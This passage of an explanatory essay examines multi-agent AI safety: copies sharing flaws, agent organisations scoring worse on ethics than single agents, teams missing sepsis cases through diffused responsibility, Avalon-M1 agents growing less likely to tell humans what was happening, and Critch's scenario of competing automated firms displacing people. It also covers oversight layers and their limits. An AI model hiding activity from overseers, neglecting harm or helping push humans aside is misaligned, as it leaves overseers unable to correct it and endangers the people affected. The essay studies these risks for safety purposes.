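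Whether the copies are one agent or many is partly a question of fact. Suppose a copy can speed up its own part of the code by using memory that the other parts need. It will take the memory if each copy wants its own part to be fast, and leave it if they all want the whole program to be fast. The researcher could find out which is true by giving some of the copies this choice.

Orseau and colleagues' arithmetic shows how strong the evidence could be. Suppose each copy has a 90% chance of leaving the memory alone if the copies share a goal, and a 30% chance if they have separate goals. Each copy that leaves the memory alone then triples the odds of a shared goal over separate goals. If 20 copies did so independently, the odds would rise by a factor of 3^20, or about 3.5 billion. But copies of the same model are not independent. If they all make the same choice for the same reason, she may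 learn little more from 20 of them than from one, so she would also have to vary the situation.

The causal test covers a case that this experiment would miss. Suppose the clock that measures speed develops a fault, so that slower code gets better times. The coordinating program will accept the slower code, because it follows a fixed rule. A copy might notice that the times make no sense and warn the researcher, but the whole system will adapt only if the coordinating program passes the warning on. If it doesn't, a system made up of a thousand agents can behave like a thermostat, following its rule without adapting.

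The approaches disagree most if the researcher replaces all 1,000 copies with another company's model but keeps the coordinating program, the shared memory and the task. The old agent is gone if the model is the individual, but it survives if the organised group is the agent, much as a company survives a complete change of staff. The group view would better predict what the system works on the next day, because the task and the records are the same, but the model view would better predict habits that came from the old weights, such as which mistakes the copies all tend to make.

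## What changes for safety if there is no single agent?

If there is no single agent, safety testers have to examine groups of AIs as well as individual ones, because a group can cause harm that no member would cause alone. Anyone trying to stop the harm also has to find out where it comes from. The table compares four possibilities.

| Case | Where the goal is | What a test of one model could miss | What stopping it would involve |
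|---|---|---|---|
| One misaligned system | In that system | Behaviour that appears only in situations outside the test | Shutting the system down everywhere it runs |
| Many copies with the same flaw | In every copy, because they share weights | Rare errors that become frequent or simultaneous | Pausing all the copies and correcting the weights |
| A harmful whole made of acceptable parts | In the group's task and the way it divides the work | Anything that depends on how members interact | Reorganising the group |
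| A competitive process that nobody directs | Nowhere, although each participant has its own goals | Pressure from rivals | Changing the incentives for all participants |

The cases can overlap, but a safeguard against one may not protect against another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates autonomous misalignment, human misuse, organisational failure and competitive deployment for much the same reason.

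Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional AGI Safety* that most of today's safety methods are designed for a single powerful AI. Even a single system may be hard to stop if it has delegated work to other agents, because an overseer has to find and stop those too.

### Copies that share a flaw

A flaw too rare for a test to find can cause frequent harm when thousands of copies are running. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one task out of a million. A test of 1,000 tasks would miss this 99.9% of the time, but 30,000 copies doing 100 tasks a day each would do it about three times a day. The failures may also happen all at once, because an unusual event that triggers the flaw in one copy may trigger it in the rest. A copy that checks the others' work may have the same blind spot.

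Shared weights make a flaw easier to correct, since the developer can fix one file and restart every copy. But by the time the flaw is found, hospitals, banks and power companies might all depend on those copies, and would need something else to do the work in the meantime.

Even a perfect test of one copy may not predict how a group of copies will behave. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied a game in which two agents each choose one of two words, and both score if the words match. They measured how four language models responded to every possible memory of recent rounds, then used those responses to simulate groups in which every agent ran on the same model. For each pair of words, they ran 1,000 games with 24 agents.

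All four models had nearly the same preference between "her" and "his" when tested alone, but in groups, two of the models settled on "her" and the other two on "his". With another pair of words, Meta's Llama model preferred one word when alone, but groups of six or more favoured the other. Larger groups were also more predictable. Above a certain size, which ranged from two agents to about 10,000, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. The word game is harmless, but it shows that a group can have a strong bias that nobody would find by testing one of its members.

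### Acceptable agents in a harmful organisation

Experiments with Anthropic's Claude models give more direct evidence of harm. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with organisations of agents in different roles on 12 tasks. In ten of the tasks, the agents acted as consultants writing a business proposal. The researchers based these tasks on cases in which American federal agencies had taken action against companies, for example over discriminatory lending. In the other two, they had the agents write software to recommend news articles or to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

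With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. An AI grader scored the proposals from 1 to 7 against principles in Claude's published constitution, and single agents scored 2.92 points higher. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused more often, but they still scored 2.27 points higher among the proposals that did what the client asked. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing who had written them also scored the single agents higher, at 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.38 for the organisations.

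The organisations overlooked ethics when they divided up the work. An agent assigned to make financial projections simply made them, while an agent working alone had to think about the whole plan. Some consultants raised concerns, but their colleagues ignored them and then stopped emailing them.

This does not happen with every model. Claude Opus 4.5 nearly closed the gap in the consulting and sepsis tasks, but not in the news task. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent gap.

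*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause with five Claude models, most of them newer, and compared a single programmer with a team of one manager and eight programmers. In the sepsis task, 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions called for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and kept the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. That budget covered treatment for only 14 patients, so no program could meet both requirements.

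The teams usually chose to save more money and miss more cases. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The difference was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. But when the task was to recommend news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A more capable model is therefore not reliably safer in a team, and a good result on one task is weak evidence of a good result on another.

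Saving money was also a goal, so the teams were not disobeying. But it is worrying that the same model made a more dangerous choice when it shared the work. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute this mainly to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. Programmers in a team finished their own part of the software but were less likely to test the whole program on patient data or to fix any harm they found. Across the five models, single agents caught an average of 24 percentage points more cases than teams. The gap fell to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. This explanation fit the news task less well.

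Adding reviewers or a group chat did not reliably help. The best remedy was to have the manager write down what the system must do to be safe and give one programmer the authority to change any file to make sure the system met those requirements. This usually brought teams close to the behaviour of single agents or better, without any change to the model.

Training agents as a group can also make them less likely to tell humans what is going on. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained organisations of up to nine agents that shared the same weights, and rewarded them only for their joint results. In the safety tests, none of the agents took control from humans or joined a cyberattack, and at least 99% of those playing engineers refused to sign a falsified safety report at every stage of training. But in the takeover and cyberattack tests, the agents became less likely to tell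 a human what was going on. In the whistleblowing test, reporting fell and later recovered.

Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, although they did not test this. Someone who checked only whether the agents refused to do harm would have given the agents nearly full marks and missed the decline in reporting.

### Processes that nobody directs

Competition could lead to disaster even if every organisation were well run. The AI researcher Andrew Critch explains how this could happen in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. Critch gives the example of a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and that friend catches up. Different people may lead at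 different times, but the group still reaches the restaurant.

Critch imagines companies adopting software that does most of a manager's job. Companies that automate less fall behind, so nearly all of them automate. They begin to trade mainly with one another, faster than governments can follow, and people enjoy plentiful cheap goods. By the time it is clear that the companies are not serving human interests, people depend on them too much to shut them down. The companies eventually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and oxygen.

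He then changes the details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up with the companies instead of being left behind. The ending stays the same because competition keeps favouring whoever produces faster. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea and comments as tkgilbert, explains that the roles and the structure of the market matter more here than what any particular company does.

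Shutting down one company would not help much, because its rivals would take over its customers. Critch suggests reducing the competitive pressure and giving AIs a strong preference against pushing humans aside. Changing the whole system might be easier than changing one member, just as it can be easier to persuade a whole group to leave a restaurant than to persuade one person to leave alone.

His stories illustrate the idea well, but they are not evidence that the process is robust, since he chose how they end. A good objection to them is that a company whose AIs really served its shareholders could be just as automated and efficient as its rivals. It would spend its profits on things people want, and there would be no reason for competition to eliminate it.

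The disagreement depends largely on whether safety makes an AI less competitive. Tomašev and colleagues think it might, because safety checks take time and computing power. A small disadvantage could matter a lot in a fast-growing economy. If careful companies double in size every 12 months and careless ones every 10, and the two groups start out equal, the careless ones will be four times as large after ten years. If safety doesn't slow a company's growth, or customers will pay extra for it, this danger is much smaller.

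### Is a collective safer than one equally capable AI?

In *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo compares a collective of AIs with a single AI that can do the same amount of high-level intellectual work.

A collective might be easier to understand than a single agent, because its members need a common language. People could make the messages simpler still by limiting how much data the members exchange. A commenter replied that a tight limit could make the messages harder to understand, because the members would compress them, and well-compressed data looks like random noise to anyone who doesn't know how to decode it.

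The flexible procedures that could help a collective improve itself might also make the collective easier for people to fix. The same commenter, however, saw no reason to assume that a single AI must be hard to change internally.

A collective may be harder to retrain than a single AI. A developer can train a single AI on a new goal, but when a group does badly, the developer may not know which members to correct. The work on Avalon-M1 weakens this argument, because its agents improved even though the training did not try to judge their individual contributions. But the training also unintentionally changed how often they reported to humans. Developers may therefore find it fairly easy to change how a group behaves, but much harder to change only the behaviour they intend to.

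Ngo thinks a collective would probably pursue goals less single-mindedly than a single agent, because its members may want different things. He adds that competition within the group could still push it towards dangerous behaviour.

Another commenter doubted that such differences make an AI "safer" in any useful sense, arguing that most kinds of advanced AI would lead to a bad future, so making one a little less goal-directed achieves very little. Ngo answered that the main arguments for danger depend on the AI being strongly goal-directed, so making it less goal-directed should reduce the risk if nothing else changes.

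He concludes that the danger depends mainly on how the members learn, and that with the same training it is unclear which arrangement would be safer. The later experiments suggest that organisation matters too, since the same Claude model could act carefully or carelessly depending on who was responsible for what.

### Would the difference matter to anyone in the way?

If a group of AIs steers the world firmly towards some outcome, the number of agents in the group may not matter to the people in its way. Ngo's comparison with chimpanzees applies here too, since chimpanzees gained little from humanity not being a single agent.

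This is a good argument against relying on numbers for safety. It is a weaker reason to ignore how a group is organised, because it assumes the group has already won. Before then, organisation affects whether anyone notices the danger and what they can do about it. A divided group may also include members who want to protect the weaker side. Chimpanzees still exist partly because some people have fought for laws to protect them.

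Fast self-improvement would be dangerous in any case. Ord gives four reasons:

- It would probably speed up AI capabilities more than safety research, careful decisions within companies or society's ability to respond.
- One misaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all the AIs that came after it.
- Each new model could be so much more capable than the last that society would have no chance to learn from the problems of moderately powerful AIs.
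- A developer a few months ahead of its rivals would have a much larger lead, so one winner might take everything.

Only the second of these reasons refers to an individual AI, and a flaw could also spread by accident if many AIs learned from the same data. The rest apply equally to a single program, a million copies or a company full of specialised systems. Some of the restrictions Ord lists would also work for all of them, including a monthly limit on capability gains and compulsory pauses at certain levels. A regulator could in principle enforce these without deciding how many agents there are, though it would have to measure the capability of the whole group.

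### Markets, institutions and limited agents

Tomašev and colleagues think that general intelligence may first appear in a group of less capable agents, which they call a patchwork AGI. For example, several specialised agents might produce a financial report that none could have written alone. If such a group formed through ordinary trade between agents, people might not notice when it reached general intelligence.

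They propose four layers of defence:

- **Market rules.** Agents would trade in a closed-off "sandbox", with monitored channels to the outside world. Each agent would have an identity linked to a legal owner. Automatic circuit breakers would slow trading if activity surged, and could pause everything except essential work.
- **Standards for each agent.** An agent would have to resist manipulation and stop on command before it could join.
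- **Monitoring.** Overseers would look for sudden jumps in what groups can do, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of data.
- **Outside regulation.** Laws, insurance and international agreements would deal with liability and prevent any group from gaining too much power.

The layers work best if they fail for different reasons. If each of the four independently misses 10% of problems, one problem in 10,000 gets past them all. If they all rely on the same flawed model, as many as one in ten could get through.

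The sandbox also has to be open enough to be useful. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) explains that a completely open sandbox would amount to agents taking part in the ordinary human economy, which is what will happen by default. Each new channel makes the sandbox more valuable but less secure. Human overseers could not check millions of transactions by hand. Central controls would also give a lot of power to whoever ran them, or to an AI that captured them.

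Monitoring is probably the least developed part. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) sets out a detailed design for an economy of agents, but acknowledges that its system could not detect a patchwork AGI as it formed. The design covers individual agents and pairs of agents, not the network as a whole.

Evans and colleagues prefer to build institutions. A court can function whoever the judge is because the roles of judge, lawyer and juror are clearly defined, and the researchers want similar roles for AIs. For example, a labour department's AI might check a company's hiring software for discrimination, and a court's AI might check the government's own systems.

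The sepsis experiment offers some support for this, because giving one agent a clear safety role and real authority made a large difference. But ordinary reviewers also had a defined role and did not reliably help. The comparison with a court also assumes that its members can think independently. If the judge, the lawyers and the jury were all copies of one model, they might make the same mistake.

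*Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, by Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, proposes deliberately limiting each agent's abilities, information and tools, and combining agents to get broad competence. An office assistant, for instance, should not let the same agent read private data, take in untrusted web pages and send messages to anyone. The agent that coordinates the others needs limits as well, because if it can see and do everything, the system is effectively a single powerful AI again.

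Strict limits on each agent in a team would make it easier to find and repair the source of a failure. Hyland and colleagues accept that a team limited in this way would have less general ability for the same computing power, and that its agents might collude. Developers now often build a team from a single general model, so they would probably adopt such limits only if customers or regulators insisted on them.

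### What do current laws regulate?

Laws on advanced AI mostly regulate the companies that make individual models or products. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on providers of general-purpose models. It has stricter rules for models that pose a "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses one if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 applies to developers of models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, and its most demanding rules are for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

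Both thresholds depend on the training of one model, so they are the same whether a company runs one copy or a million. A group of smaller models might not reach either threshold, however capable the group was. The European law also covers AI systems, which can contain several models, so a company that sold a team of agents as one product would probably be responsible for the whole team. It is much less clear who would be responsible if agents from 50 companies caused harm by trading with one another.

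Tomašev and colleagues suggest company law as a guide. A court can hold a firm liable for what its employees did together without deciding how much each contributed, and the law could treat a collective of AIs similarly. But a firm has a registered name, owners and assets. For a loose group of agents, someone would first have to work out which agents belonged to it and who should pay.
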